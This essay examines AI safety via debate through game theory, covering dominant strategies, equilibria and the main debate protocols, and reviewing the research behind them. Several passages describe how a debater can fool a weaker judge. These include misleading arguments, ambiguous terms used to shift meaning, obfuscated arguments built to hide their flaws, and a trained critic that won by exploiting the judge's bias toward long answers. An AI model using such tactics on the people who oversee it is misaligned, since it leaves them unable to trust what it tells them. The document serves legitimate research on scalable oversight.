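# Dominant strategies in debate and challenge protocols: when the best move does not depend on guessing the opponent

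## Judged debate as a game

In a judged debate, two parties argue for competing answers and a judge picks a winner. Courts work roughly this way. Since 2018, AI researchers have studied the format as a way to supervise AI systems on questions that people cannot check. Two systems argue, a judge who knows less than either decides which argued better, and both systems learn from the verdict as their reward. The debate protocol is the set of rules for who may say what, in which order, and how the judge decides.

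Game theory is the mathematics of situations in which each party's result depends on what the others choose. We can use it to study what such rules encourage. In particular, we can determine whether a debater needs to know what the opponent will do before choosing a good argument.

AI researchers also use the word "debate" when several models discuss a question in rounds and then take a majority vote. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) distinguishes this from judged debate. A discussion that ends in a vote has no judge and no loser.

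### The debate of 2018

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) described the simplest version in *AI safety via debate*. Two agents see a question and each states an answer, possibly the same one. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and decides who wins, following an instruction such as "reward the agent who said the most useful true thing". Each agent tries to maximise its probability of winning, which equals its expected payoff if a win counts as one and a loss as zero.

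"AI safety via debate" uses choosing a vacation destination as its running example. Alice proposes Alaska. Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge may change sides after every statement. The debate stops when one agent no longer expects another statement to change the judge's mind. Alice may not switch to Hawaii halfway through, because switching concedes that Bali beat Alaska. So the judge sees only the one line of argument on which the two opponents ended up disagreeing, rather than all the considerations about vacations.

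In this game, both agents may give the true answer and compete over who supports it better, so neither has to defend a falsehood. In many later versions, one debater proposes an answer and the other attacks it.

The argument for judged debate depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treat this as an empirical question whose answer may vary between settings. If the claim holds, they hope that in every equilibrium of the game (defined below) both agents try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can, and that training can get close to such an equilibrium. They also proved a theorem about which problems debate could settle with perfect play and an idealised judge, but it does not establish the central claim for human judges.

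Their one experiment gives some support. They replaced the human judge with an image classifier that sees only a few pixels of a handwritten digit. One player argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns revealing pixels. From six random pixels, the classifier named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When the players chose the six pixels and the liar had to name its false digit in advance, the honest player won on 88.9% of images. When the liar didn't have to name a digit and won on any wrong guess by the judge, the honest player's share fell to 74.4%. With four pixels, the two figures were 85.2% and 59.7%. The judge was the same in both conditions, so requiring the liar to commit raised the honest player's share by 14.5 points with six pixels and 25.5 points with four.

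### Strategies, payoffs and equilibrium

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* defines a *pure strategy* as one that specifies a player's choice for every occasion when she has to choose. A debater's pure strategy specifies which answer to give to each question and what to say next after any possible sequence of statements. A *mixed strategy* picks among pure strategies at random with fixed probabilities. A *payoff matrix* is a table with a row for each of the first player's strategies and a column for each of the second player's. Each cell gives the result when the row's strategy is played against the column's.

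In a *zero-sum game*, one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. The debate game is, strictly speaking, constant-sum, because its payoffs of one and zero add up to one, but subtracting a half from every payoff makes it zero-sum without changing either player's preferences. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) also use payoffs that add up to one in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a generator, which solves mathematics problems, against a critic, which argues that the solution is wrong, and sampled the judge's verdict eight times. If six of the eight verdicts favour the generator, it gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25.

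The agents' interests are opposed by design. Irving and colleagues point out that nobody has a definition of honesty to use in rewarding both agents for it, and the agents might settle on lies that agree with each other. They also note that when only wins and losses count, a debater who is behind has nothing more to lose and may gamble on a misleading statement.

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, shrink a full debate to a payoff matrix by separating the choice of answers from the arguing that follows. Once both sides have chosen their answers, the rest is a zero-sum game in which each side sees every earlier statement. All equilibria of such a game give the same expected payoff, which they call its value. Each cell of the matrix holds the value for one pair of answers. This assumes that both sides will argue optimally after choosing their answers,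 which is a strong assumption for real debaters.

A *best reply* is a strategy that does at least as well as any other against a given strategy of the opponent. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which each is a best reply to the others, so no player gains by changing strategy alone. The definition places no condition on how well a player's equilibrium strategy does against opponents who depart from theirs.

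It also doesn't guarantee that the equilibrium answer is true. Sornwanee (2026), in *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates*, criticises the 2018 paper for mentioning the zero-sum property without analysing the game, and offers a small model in which equilibrium answers can be true or false. Every agent knows which of two answers is right. The agents commit to answers one after another, and each mainly wants the judge to pick its own. If they disagree, they present evidence to a judge who adds it up without considering who selected it. With two agents, both give the true answer when truth is slightly easier to support than falsehood, even if they mildly prefer the judge to be wrong. When truth is slightly harder to support, both give the false answer, even if they mildly prefer the judge to be right, so the judge sees two experts agree and no debate takes place. The model is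 very stylised, but it shows how much the 2018 paper's case for debate depends on its central claim.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) uses two further terms for what a designer wants from a protocol in which Alice defends a claim and Bob attacks it. *Completeness* means that if the claim is correct, Alice can win by playing honestly, whatever Bob does. *Soundness* means that if the claim is wrong, Bob can win with overwhelming probability, whatever Alice does. A protocol can have one without the other. For example, a judge who always sides with Alice gives perfect completeness and no soundness. The phrase "Bob can win" in the definition of soundness is ambiguous, because he might have one method that works against every false defence, or he might need a different reply to each.

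Some theorists define their goal by equilibrium instead. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) counts a protocol as successful if, in every equilibrium of its game, the answering debater is right on almost all questions. This condition applies only to play at equilibrium, so a debater may still have to predict what the other will do before play reaches that point.

### A table with one changed entry

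Suppose Alice and Bob have already chosen their answers, and each now picks either an accurate argument or a misleading one. The numbers are invented. Each entry is Alice's chance of winning, and Bob's chance is the rest.

| | Bob argues accurately | Bob misleads |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice argues accurately** | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| **Alice misleads** | 0.2 | 0.5 |

This example assumes the central claim, that a lie usually loses to an accurate argument. If Bob argues accurately, Alice wins 50% of the time by arguing accurately and 20% by misleading. If Bob misleads, she wins 80% of the time by arguing accurately and 50% by misleading. So she should argue accurately in either case, and the same is true for Bob. Both arguing accurately is the only equilibrium, and neither has to predict the other's choice to reach it.

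The lower-left entry might be 0.6 instead of 0.2 if the judge is easily swayed by some kind of confident overstatement that Alice can make in her role and Bob cannot rebut in the space he has.

| | Bob argues accurately | Bob misleads |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice argues accurately** | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| **Alice misleads** | **0.6** | 0.5 |

Alice should still be accurate if Bob misleads, but she should mislead if he is accurate, so her best argument now depends on what she expects him to do. If she thinks Bob will argue accurately with probability q, then accuracy wins her 0.5q + 0.8(1 − q), which is 0.8 − 0.3q, and misleading wins her 0.6q + 0.5(1 − q), which is 0.5 + 0.1q. The advantage of accuracy shrinks as q rises, and accuracy is the better choice only if q is below three quarters.

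Bob, by contrast, does best when he matches Alice. If she argues accurately, he gets 0.5 by doing the same and 0.2 by misleading. If she misleads, he gets 0.5 by misleading and 0.4 by arguing accurately. No cell of the table is stable, because one player can always gain by switching. Starting from mutual accuracy, Alice switches to a misleading argument, Bob follows, Alice switches back to accuracy, and Bob follows again, which returns them to mutual accuracy.

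The game still has a mixed-strategy equilibrium, in which Bob argues accurately three quarters of the time, Alice does so one quarter of the time, and Alice wins 57.5% of debates. As encyclopedia.com's *Game Theory* explains, each player's mixture in such an equilibrium makes the other indifferent between the options. Alice therefore gains nothing by sticking to one quarter, and if she suspects that Bob argues accurately even slightly more or less than three quarters of the time, one of her two arguments becomes strictly better. The same article notes that players can predict a particular equilibrium only if they have enough information to infer each other's choices.

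Alice does not need to guess Bob's move if she is content with 57.5%, because her mixture secures that much whatever he does. But the mixture requires her to mislead the judge three times out of four, which the designer did not intend, and she gives up the 80% she would get by being accurate if Bob always misleads.

In the game shown in the table, honesty becomes the best choice whatever the opponent does if each debater must choose a style of argument before a coin toss decides who plays Alice's part. An accurate debater facing a misleading one then wins with probability 0.8 in Alice's part and 0.4 in Bob's, or 0.6 on average. Two debaters of the same style each win with probability 0.5, so accuracy is again the better choice against either style. The rule fails if debaters can fit the argument to the role after the toss, and with other numbers it could favour the misleading style. With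 a third style available, the three might beat one another in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Real debaters have an enormous number of things they could say, so the general question is which protocols make honesty the best choice against any opponent, under what assumptions about the judge and the debaters, and with what trade-offs.

*Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists two questions closely related to this one as open problems: how robust alignment proposals are to a change of equilibrium concept, and under what assumptions debate protocols fail.

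### When the opponent keeps changing

Guessing the opponent's move matters more for trained AI systems than the table suggests. Training runs many debates and adjusts each debater toward whatever has been winning, rather than computing an equilibrium. The usual method is self-play, in which a system competes against copies of itself, so the opponent changes whenever the debater does. An argument that was a best reply earlier in training may later stop being one. In the altered table, two debaters who keep adapting to each other's latest strategy can cycle through the four cells indefinitely.

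Irving and colleagues describe a cycle like this in words. Both agents learn to be honest and to point out flaws. With no lies to practice on, they forget how to expose them, and then one agent goes back to lying and wins for a while. Irving and colleagues knew of no theory explaining why self-play should settle at optimal play, and OpenAI's announcement of the proposal, *AI safety via debate* (2018), acknowledges that nothing guarantees optimal play or correct statements.

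One known remedy is fictitious self-play, which *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes as training an agent against an even mixture of all its earlier versions. This counters the cycles but can waste many games on opponents that are much too weak, so a refinement picks the harder ones more often. A pool of opponents isn't always necessary. The first AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, trained against one, but its successors did not.

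Kenton and colleagues' experiment suggests that debate training need not cycle either. They trained one model in both roles at once, with a fixed, weaker judge. In self-play, the win rate can stay steady while both players are still changing, so they also matched saved versions of each debater against opponents from slightly earlier and slightly later in training. Early on, each side improved against a fixed opponent. After about 40% of the training steps, the results were fairly stable, with no clear cycling. The experiment covered only one kind of task, and comparing versions from nearby points in training could miss a slow return to an old strategy.

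The critic also did not become fully honest. One version of its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, but its reward rose only when the generator lost, and by late training it rarely conceded. In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic grew verbose and won on almost all problems by exploiting the judge's bias toward length. In effect, training follows the payoffs, and prompt instructions that conflict with them have little influence.

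If honest argument is a best reply to every opponent, then every stage of training pushes in the same direction, even as the opponent changes. Li and colleagues claim that training toward this kind of equilibrium is in practice much more stable than training toward one in which the best reply depends on the opponent's strategy. That seems plausible, at least for instability caused by changes in the opponent.

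A debater that doesn't need to guess what its opponent will do may still have to guess what will convince the judge. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) object that earlier theory analysed the game as if the debaters already knew how the judge decides. In training, debaters have to learn this from the judge's verdicts, and they may be unable to find a winning strategy even when one exists. The paper constructs cases in which opposed debaters cannot learn the right answers, while debaters who cooperate learn them after a fixed number of mistakes.

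## Dominant strategies and weaker guarantees

Two theorems can both state that honest debaters win but guarantee different things. The difference usually lies in the order of "every" and "some". Let u(s, t) be Alice's chance of winning when she plays strategy s and Bob plays strategy t, with the question held fixed. Bob's chance is 1 − u(s, t), and each definition below applies to him with the roles swapped.

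### Dominance

Strategy s *strictly dominates* strategy s′ if u(s, t) > u(s′, t) for every t. It *weakly dominates* s′ if u(s, t) ≥ u(s′, t) for every t and u(s, t) > u(s′, t) for at least one t. A *dominant strategy* s is a best reply to every strategy of the opponent, meaning that u(s, t) ≥ u(s′, t) for every s′ and every t. It is strictly dominant if it strictly dominates all the alternatives, and only weakly dominant if it may tie with some of them. In the previous section's first table, where a lie usually lost to an accurate argument, accuracy was strictly dominant for Alice.

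Exact dominance is hard to achieve in a protocol with any randomness, so it is useful to allow a margin. A strategy s is *ε-dominant* if u(s, t) ≥ u(s′, t) − ε for every alternative s′ and every opponent strategy t. With ε = 0.05, a debater playing such a strategy could raise her chance of winning by at most five percentage points if she learned her opponent's whole plan. The guarantee is useful only when ε is small, because every strategy in a win-or-lose game is 1-dominant.

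Izmalkov (2005) points out in *Bayesian-Nash games* that it is enough to test a strategy for dominance against the opponent's pure strategies. If the opponent randomises, Alice's result is an average of her results against the pure strategies in the mixture. He adds that if a mixed strategy is dominant, so is every pure strategy it uses. A player with an exactly dominant strategy therefore never needs to randomise.

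### A high enough chance of winning

The *guaranteed value* of a strategy s is the payoff it secures against the worst opponent, which is the largest v such that u(s, t) ≥ v for every opponent strategy t. A *maximin strategy* has the highest guaranteed value available. Neither definition compares s with the best reply to the strategy the opponent actually plays.

A dominant strategy is always maximin, because it does at least as well as each alternative against every opponent, including the worst one. The value it guarantees can still be low. In the first table, for example, accuracy guarantees Alice only 0.5.

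A guaranteed value is enough to establish approximate dominance when it is close to the maximum payoff. If a strategy s in a win-or-lose game wins with probability at least 1 − ε against every opponent, then s is ε-dominant. Let u(s, t) be the probability that s wins against opponent t. For any alternative s′, u(s′, t) ≤ 1. Since u(s, t) ≥ 1 − ε, switching from s to s′ gains at most ε.

This lemma connects completeness and soundness with incentives. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) defines a protocol as including a prescribed honest strategy for each side. Completeness requires honest Alice to win with at least a fixed probability c, above one half, and soundness requires honest Bob to win with at least a fixed probability that is also above one half. The honest strategies must run within a time limit, but their opponents may compute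 for as long as they like.

By the lemma, Alice's honest strategy is (1 − c)-dominant when the claim is true. The margin 1 − c may be large for a single run, but the judge can shrink it by running the debate many times and taking the majority verdict. An honest side that wins each run with probability two thirds wins a majority of 51 runs more than 99% of the time.

The lemma covers only the side that is right. When the claim is false, soundness limits what Alice can win against an honest Bob, but it doesn't determine her best strategy against a careless Bob, which may well be to mislead the judge. Letting Alice choose which answer to defend removes this problem for her if completeness holds for whichever answer is correct.

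The lemma also requires a guaranteed value close to the highest possible payoff. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, payoffs run from −1 to 1, and an honest Alice is guaranteed an expected payoff of only 1/ρ^(d+1) on most questions, where d is the number of levels at which she splits a claim into sub-claims and ρ measures how strongly errors in the sub-claims can affect the conclusion. With ρ = 4 and d = 2, the guarantee is 1/64. She may do much better against a careless Bob, but the bound does not show that honesty would then be her best reply.

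### Matching pennies and a list of eight papers

In matching pennies, Alice and Bob each show heads or tails, and Alice wins if the coins match. If she shows heads with probability p, she wins with probability p if Bob shows heads and 1 − p if he shows tails. Alice can win with certainty against either choice by matching it, so a dominant strategy would have to win with certainty against both. No value of p does this, so the game has no dominant strategy. Showing heads with probability 1/2 guarantees Alice a 1/2 chance of winning, the best available guarantee, but if Bob always shows heads, she would win every time by also showing heads.

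The same gap appears in an example closer to debate. Li and colleagues imagine Alice defending a conclusion by claiming that most papers in the field support it. Suppose there are twelve papers and she lists eight as supportive. If only six are, at least two entries on her list are wrong. Bob picks one entry, the judge checks it, and Bob wins if it is wrong. Assume Bob can't tell correct entries from wrong ones and Alice chooses the order of the list.

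A Bob who picks at random wins with probability at least 2/8, or 1/4. He can't guarantee more because, whatever method he uses, the two positions he checks least often get at most a quarter of his checks between them, and Alice could put her two wrong entries there. Random picking is therefore maximin. But if Alice habitually puts the wrong entries at the bottom of the list, Bob would win every time by checking the last one. Random picking falls short of that by 3/4, so it is far from dominant.

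Repetition strengthens the guarantee. Suppose Alice draws up a fresh list for each of eleven runs, and Bob wins if he finds a wrong entry in any of them. He now misses every time with probability at most (3/4)^11, or about 4%. Random picking then wins with probability at least 95% against every Alice who defends the false claim, so by the lemma it is 0.05-dominant. Li and colleagues use repetition in the same way. Here Bob does need to randomise, because an Alice who knew a fixed schedule of checks could put her wrong entries where he wouldn't look in every run.

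The rule that one catch is enough also matters, because a Bob who wins a quarter of the runs would usually lose the debate under the majority rule of Brown-Cohen and colleagues. An honest Alice can accept the one-catch rule only because her list contains no wrong entries, so she never loses a run as long as the judge checks correctly.

### One reply for all liars, or one for each

Soundness in its strong form means that Bob has a single strategy t that wins with high probability against every dishonest strategy s of Alice. A *Stackelberg guarantee* means that for every dishonest s, Bob has some strategy t that wins against it, where t may depend on s. Strong soundness implies a Stackelberg guarantee, but the reverse doesn't follow.

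For any fixed order of the eight papers, Bob has a reply that is certain to catch Alice, but no single method guarantees him more than a 1/4 chance against every order. If Alice can commit to shuffling the list, even Bob's best reply catches her only 1/4 of the time, so knowing her strategy in advance no longer helps him. The strength of a Stackelberg guarantee can therefore depend on whether it covers liars who randomise. The minimax theorem, covered in a later section, gives conditions under which the order of "every" and "some" no longer affects the value of the game once both sides can randomise.

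The main theorem of *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* gives the two sides different guarantees. If the questions have suitable decompositions, Alice has one honest strategy that earns her a guaranteed payoff against every Bob, however much computing power he has. Bob gets only a Stackelberg guarantee, named after games in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower sees it before replying. For every strategy of Alice's, he has a reply that keeps her average payoff over the questions low unless she mostly answers correctly.

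This is because the proof fits Bob's reply to Alice's particular strategy. Bob has to assign her sub-claims probabilities that she can't tell apart from the truth, and he finds them by querying her strategy many times, so that strategy must be fixed.

The value of a Stackelberg guarantee depends on how well Bob adapts to changes in Alice. If training finds a good reply to each new version of her, she gains nothing by lying. The same paper proves that, under its assumptions about the questions, Alice answers almost all of them correctly whenever she leads and both sides play close to optimally. But this guarantee doesn't cover a Bob who last trained against an earlier version of Alice. Li and colleagues call the Stackelberg condition "technically much weaker" than dominance, which seems fair.

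### When the debaters know different things

Real debaters often have private information. For example, Bob may know of a counterexample that Alice has never seen. In game theory, a player's *type* is all the relevant information that only she knows, and her strategy specifies what she does for each type she might have.

Izmalkov compares three conditions for such games. In a *Bayesian-Nash equilibrium*, each type of each player does as well as she can on average, given the probabilities of the other players' types and the strategies those players follow. In an *ex post equilibrium*, no player could gain by switching strategies even if she knew everyone's type, as long as the others follow their equilibrium strategies. A *dominant strategy* is at least as good as any alternative for every combination of types and every strategy the others might use, including ones that make no sense for them.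 So every equilibrium in dominant strategies is an ex post equilibrium, and every ex post equilibrium is a Bayesian-Nash equilibrium.

Auctions show the difference. In a first-price auction, the highest sealed bid wins and the winner pays that bid. With two bidders whose values are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, in equilibrium each bids half of what the object is worth to them. A bidder with a value of 0.8 bids 0.4. If she learned that her rival had bid 0.1, she would wish she had bid less, so the equilibrium is Bayesian-Nash but not ex post. In a second-price auction, the winner pays the second-highest bid. A bidder's own bid affects whether she wins but not what she pays if she wins, so bidding her true value is a dominant strategy.

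The second-price auction has other ex post equilibria. Suppose one bidder always bids 1 and her rival always bids 0. She gets the object for nothing, and he could win it only by paying 1, which is at least as much as it is worth to him. Neither would switch after learning the other's value. But bidding 1 is safe for her only while he bids 0. If he bid 0.9 and she valued the object at 0.5, she would pay 0.9 for it.

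An ex post equilibrium may also fail to exist. In an example from Brown University's *Bayesian Games* (2025), the second player wants to match the first player's action, but the first player's best action depends on private information, so no single action by the second player matches it in every case. A debater is in a similar position if they have to prepare one rebuttal before learning what kind of evidence the other side holds.

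*Robust mechanism design* (2005) shows that when players have *private values*, a designer who can achieve a result through an ex post equilibrium can also achieve it through dominant strategies. Private values means that what an outcome is worth to a player doesn't depend on what the others know. Judged debate looks roughly like this, because a debater cares about the verdict and not about her opponent's secrets. However, the designer may need different rules to get dominant strategies. An ex post equilibrium of a given protocol isn't always dominant, as the auction with bids of 1 and 0 shows.

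### Three things a player might have to guess

A player may have to guess what her opponent will choose, what his options are, and whether he is rational. The notions defined so far differ in which of these guesses they remove.

| | Guess his choice? | Guess his options? | Guess whether he is rational? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nash equilibrium** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Ex post equilibrium** | Yes, but not his type | Yes | Yes |
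| **Stackelberg guarantee** | Yes, or observe it | Not within the modelled list | No |
| **Guaranteed value** | Not to secure the minimum | Not within the modelled list | No |
| **Dominant strategy** | No | Not within the modelled list | No |

None of them fully removes the need to guess the opponent's options, because "every t" covers only the options the analyst listed. A dominant strategy stays dominant if the opponent has fewer options than that, but a new option can make it no longer dominant. Suppose Bob could give the judge more claims than Alice has space to answer, and that accuracy then won her 0.3 and misleading 0.4. Accuracy would no longer be dominant in the first table.

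Brown University describes a way to model games in which one player is unsure how many actions another has. The modeller adds a dummy action to the smaller version of the game so that every version has the same list of actions. This works only for actions the modeller has thought of. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cover a great many opponents by allowing them unlimited computing time, but these opponents can still influence the judge only through messages, and the model fixes in advance how the judge responds to those messages.

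Another of Brown University's examples shows most clearly how a player can rely on an opponent's rationality. Each player picks C or D. The first player is better off with D whatever the second does. The second does best to match, getting 1 if both play D, 2 if both play C, and 0 otherwise. He can work out that a rational opponent plays D, and so play D himself. But if the first player mistakenly plays C, the second gets 0 instead of the 2 he would have got by playing C. The notes call the outcome a dominant-strategy equilibrium, but D is dominant only for the first player. The second chooses it because he predicts that his opponent will reason correctly.

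### What dominance leaves out

Dominance concerns what happens when one player changes strategy and the other does not. It does not limit what two debaters might gain by changing strategies together. A later section covers this problem, called collusion.

Weak dominance also allows ties. In Li and colleagues' protocol, an honest Alice with a suitable decomposition always wins, so every strategy earns Bob zero against her, and following the protocol is no better for him than anything else. Training against a perfectly honest Alice would therefore give Bob no reason to keep looking for errors. The cycle that Irving and colleagues described begins this way. Strict dominance would rule out such ties, but Bob can't have a strictly dominant strategy in any protocol where an honest Alice always wins.

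A player may not realise she has a dominant strategy (a problem discussed under obvious dominance in the section on level-k reasoning), or she may be unable to carry it out. Li and colleagues' guarantee for Alice assumes that she can find a suitable decomposition and correctly answer every sub-claim in it within a given time. If she can't, the honest strategy isn't available to her, and the theorem doesn't cover what she should do instead.

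New abilities can also end a strategy's dominance. In the previous section's altered table, accuracy stopped being dominant for Alice once she had a single new trick. This can't happen to a strategy whose dominance follows from the lemma, because it already always wins and no new trick of the player's own can do better. But a new trick of the opponent's can lower the value the strategy guarantees.

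## Recursive debate and the guarantees of its first protocols

Many correct arguments are too long for a judge to read, so in recursive debate the judge checks only a small part. Alice splits her claim into sub-claims that together settle it, and Bob picks one to dispute. Alice then splits that one, and they continue until the disputed sub-claim is small enough for the judge to check. Whoever is right about that sub-claim wins the debate.

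Barnes, Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with prime numbers in *Writeup* (2020). In a slightly expanded version of their example, Alice claims there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. She says that five of them lie between 1 and 10 and four between 11 and 20, and the judge checks that five and four make nine. Bob has done his own count, so he disputes the five. Alice then says that three primes lie between 1 and 5 and two between 6 and 10. Bob disputes the two. The judge tests the numbers from 6 to 10, finds that only 7 is prime, and declares Bob the winner.

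Bob can do this with any false total. If Alice's parts add up to a false total, at least one part is wrong, and he disputes that one. If the total is right and Alice splits it honestly, every part is right and he has nothing to attack. Twenty halvings reduce a million numbers to one, so the judge has very little to do. But Bob needs to know the correct count for every range Alice might name.

### Debaters with unlimited computing power

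The theorem that Irving and colleagues proved in 2018 applies to every problem in the class PSPACE, which includes much more than counting. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, meaning an amount that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, even if the computer needs exponential time. For each such problem, a designer can choose a fast judge so that optimal play in a debate of moderate length gives the right answer.

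The debater who is right has a single strategy that wins against every opponent, so honesty is dominant for that debater, but finding the winning moves may take exponential computing time. Irving and colleagues treat the theorem as an analogy and don't expect machine learning to solve every problem in PSPACE. The theorem also assumes a judge who applies a precise rule without error, so it doesn't address the difficulties of ordinary language.

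### Ambiguous words and cross-examination

Barnes and colleagues ran into those difficulties when they tried debate with people at OpenAI in the second half of 2019. An honest debater defended the right answer to a physics puzzle, and a dishonest one defended a clearly worse answer. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes. Early free-text debates didn't work reliably, even when smart, motivated judges spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debater ignored questions, pretended not to understand them, or steered the discussion away from the weak part of the argument.

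The team introduced recursion to focus the debate on one claim at a time, but this revealed a different problem. Debaters had 250 characters per argument, too few to define an unfamiliar concept precisely, so the dishonest debater could decide later what a phrase had meant.

One puzzle involved an iceberg with a large air bubble, floating in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg's displacement increases, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" includes the air, its displacement doesn't change. If it means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but the water needn't spill over. The dishonest debater could switch between these meanings, claiming to mean only the ice when the honest debater disputed the increase, and both the ice and the air when the honest debater disputed the spilling.

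So the honest debater had to anticipate how the opponent would later read the term, and even that wasn't enough, because the opponent could choose the reading after seeing which step was under dispute. Asking for clarification or explaining the equivocation to the judge worked only sometimes.

The team's answer was cross-examination. Whenever a debater makes a statement, the protocol saves a copy of the debater at that point. The opponent can later question the copy, which hasn't seen the rest of the debate, and show its answers to the judge. In the iceberg debate, the honest debater asks a copy whether the displacement is of the ice alone or of the ice and the air, then disputes whichever step is false under the copy's answer. If copies give different answers to the same question, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction.

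Cross-examination lets the honest debater learn what the opponent means before choosing what to dispute. The formal argument for it also assumes that the two debaters are copies of each other, so the honest one already knows what the other would answer, or how likely each answer is. The argument therefore relies on the honest debater being able to predict the opponent, and does not show that prediction is unnecessary.

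Nobody can copy a human debater, so the team used a substitute that relied on good faith. If a debater gave an unexpected answer about an earlier statement, both debaters went back to the round where the statement first appeared, the debater confirmed the answer, and they replayed the debate from there. If a debate ended without backtracking, each side had correctly predicted every answer it wanted to use.

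In theory, cross-examination makes debate more powerful. For debaters with unlimited computing power, it extends the 2018 result from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that contains PSPACE and also includes problems whose solutions take exponentially long to check. But Barnes and colleagues suspected that the resulting game has no equilibrium. A debater wants to be unpredictable to its opponent but give the same answers as its own copies. They compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, in which all four players think alike, teammates lose unless they make the same move, and neither team can coordinate in secret. If they are right, the rules can't give both debaters a dominant strategy, because a pair of dominant strategies is always an equilibrium.

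The instructions to the judge also did not guarantee that honesty was a dominant strategy. Judges were to assume that at least one debater was completely honest. Barnes and colleagues argued that it doesn't matter how judges behave when both debaters lie, because honest play is optimal as long as it beats every dishonest strategy more than half the time. In a game where both sides have the same options, this condition makes honesty a maximin strategy but not necessarily a dominant one, because a lie tailored to a particular liar might beat that liar more often than honesty does.

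### Obfuscated arguments

Even when every term is clear, Bob still has to find a false sub-claim. Barnes couldn't do this when she played both sides of a debate about water squirting from two pipes. She was confident that, without friction, both jets had to reach equally far, because otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. The dishonest side used Bernoulli's principle, which relates the speed of a fluid to its pressure, to argue that one jet reached further. She was fairly sure the argument was wrong but couldn't say where.

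Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument in *Debate update* (2020). It has only a few flaws and too many steps for random checking to find one, and neither debater knows where the flaws are. They also show how to build one in formal logic, where "A implies F" is false only if A is true and F is false. Suppose Alice wants to defend a false claim F.

1. She picks a statement A that neither debater can evaluate and that seems about 50% likely to be true.
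2. She claims that A is true and that A implies F. Exactly one of these claims is false. If A is true, it doesn't imply F, and if A is false, then the claim that it is true is wrong.
3. Bob disputes one of the two claims, which we can call P. Alice picks another uncertain statement, C, and claims that C implies P, and that "C implies P" implies P. If P is true, both of these claims are true. If P is false, exactly one of them is false, and which one depends on C.
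4. She repeats the third step for as many rounds as the debate lasts.

After ten rounds of splitting, the debate can end at any of 1,024 claims, only one of which is false. Alice doesn't know which one it is and doesn't need to. Bob knows that F is false, but he can only guess at each split, so he reaches the false claim with probability 1/1,024.

The same thing can happen with a question that both debaters can answer easily. Take a number that is the product of two very large primes. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors, and RSA encryption relies on this. Alice claims that the number is prime. She divides the range of possible factors into intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob knows that at least one of these claims about the intervals is false, but he would have to factor the number to say which.

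This removes the honest side's guarantee when computing power is limited. Every false argument still has some sequence of disputes that leads to a false step, so a winning reply exists, but Bob can't work out what it is. If Alice makes q sub-claims at each of d levels, with one false sub-claim at each level along the path to the flaw, Bob catches her in only about one in q^d debates by disputing at random, which is far too rare to discourage lying in training.

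The judge can't solve the problem by siding with Bob whenever he says there is a flaw somewhere, because Bob could say the same about a long, correct proof. Checking individual steps won't reliably tell the two cases apart, since every step of the correct proof is right and so is nearly every step of the obfuscated argument. The protocol therefore loses soundness if the judge trusts Alice and completeness if the judge trusts Bob.

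Barnes and Christiano believed they could construct obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they had been studying. The discussion under their post suggests that nobody had systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws, so it is unclear how well the arguments would hold up. Barnes and Christiano concluded that if debaters have limited computing power, we can trust an argument only if it is short enough to search for a flaw, or robust enough that it would take many flaws to make it wrong. Debaters who can search every step of an argument could also write the whole argument down.

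### Doubly-efficient debate

Doubly-efficient debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2023, takes that route. In its simplest protocol, Alice writes out every step of her argument, Bob points to one step, and the judge checks only that step. If Alice's answer is wrong, at least one step must be wrong, and Bob finds it by carrying out the same steps himself and comparing. Even if Alice spends unlimited computing time looking for a better lie, the lie will still contain a wrong step that Bob can find with limited effort.

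"Doubly efficient" refers to the honest debater and the judge. If the full argument takes T steps, the honest side needs computing time of at most a constant times T log T, which is only slightly more than writing out the argument. The number of human judgements doesn't grow with T. As long as people always give the same answer to the same question, the honest side wins every time, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. Honesty is then exactly dominant for the side that is right, as in the 2018 result, but now the honest side has enough computing power to carry out its strategy.

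People don't always agree, so a second version has Alice state, for each judgement, the probability that a person would say yes. The debaters then draw an answer at random with that probability and continue. Bob can stop the debate if he thinks a probability is wrong. Suppose Alice leaves a study out of a review on caffeine and learning because she thinks there is a 3/4 chance that a person would find a clear flaw in its method. If Bob objects, the judge asks human raters, and Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 3/4.

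In this version the honest side wins at least three fifths of the time, again against unlimited opponents, and repetition can raise that figure. The theorem requires that the final answer not be too sensitive to the individual judgements. If the probability of every judgement shifts by at most δ, the probability of the final answer may shift by at most Kδ, for some number K. The number of human judgements grows with K². For K = 1, the formula in the published protocol gives about 20 million samples of a single judgement. A constant number of judgements can therefore be large, although constants in proofs are often much larger than necessary.

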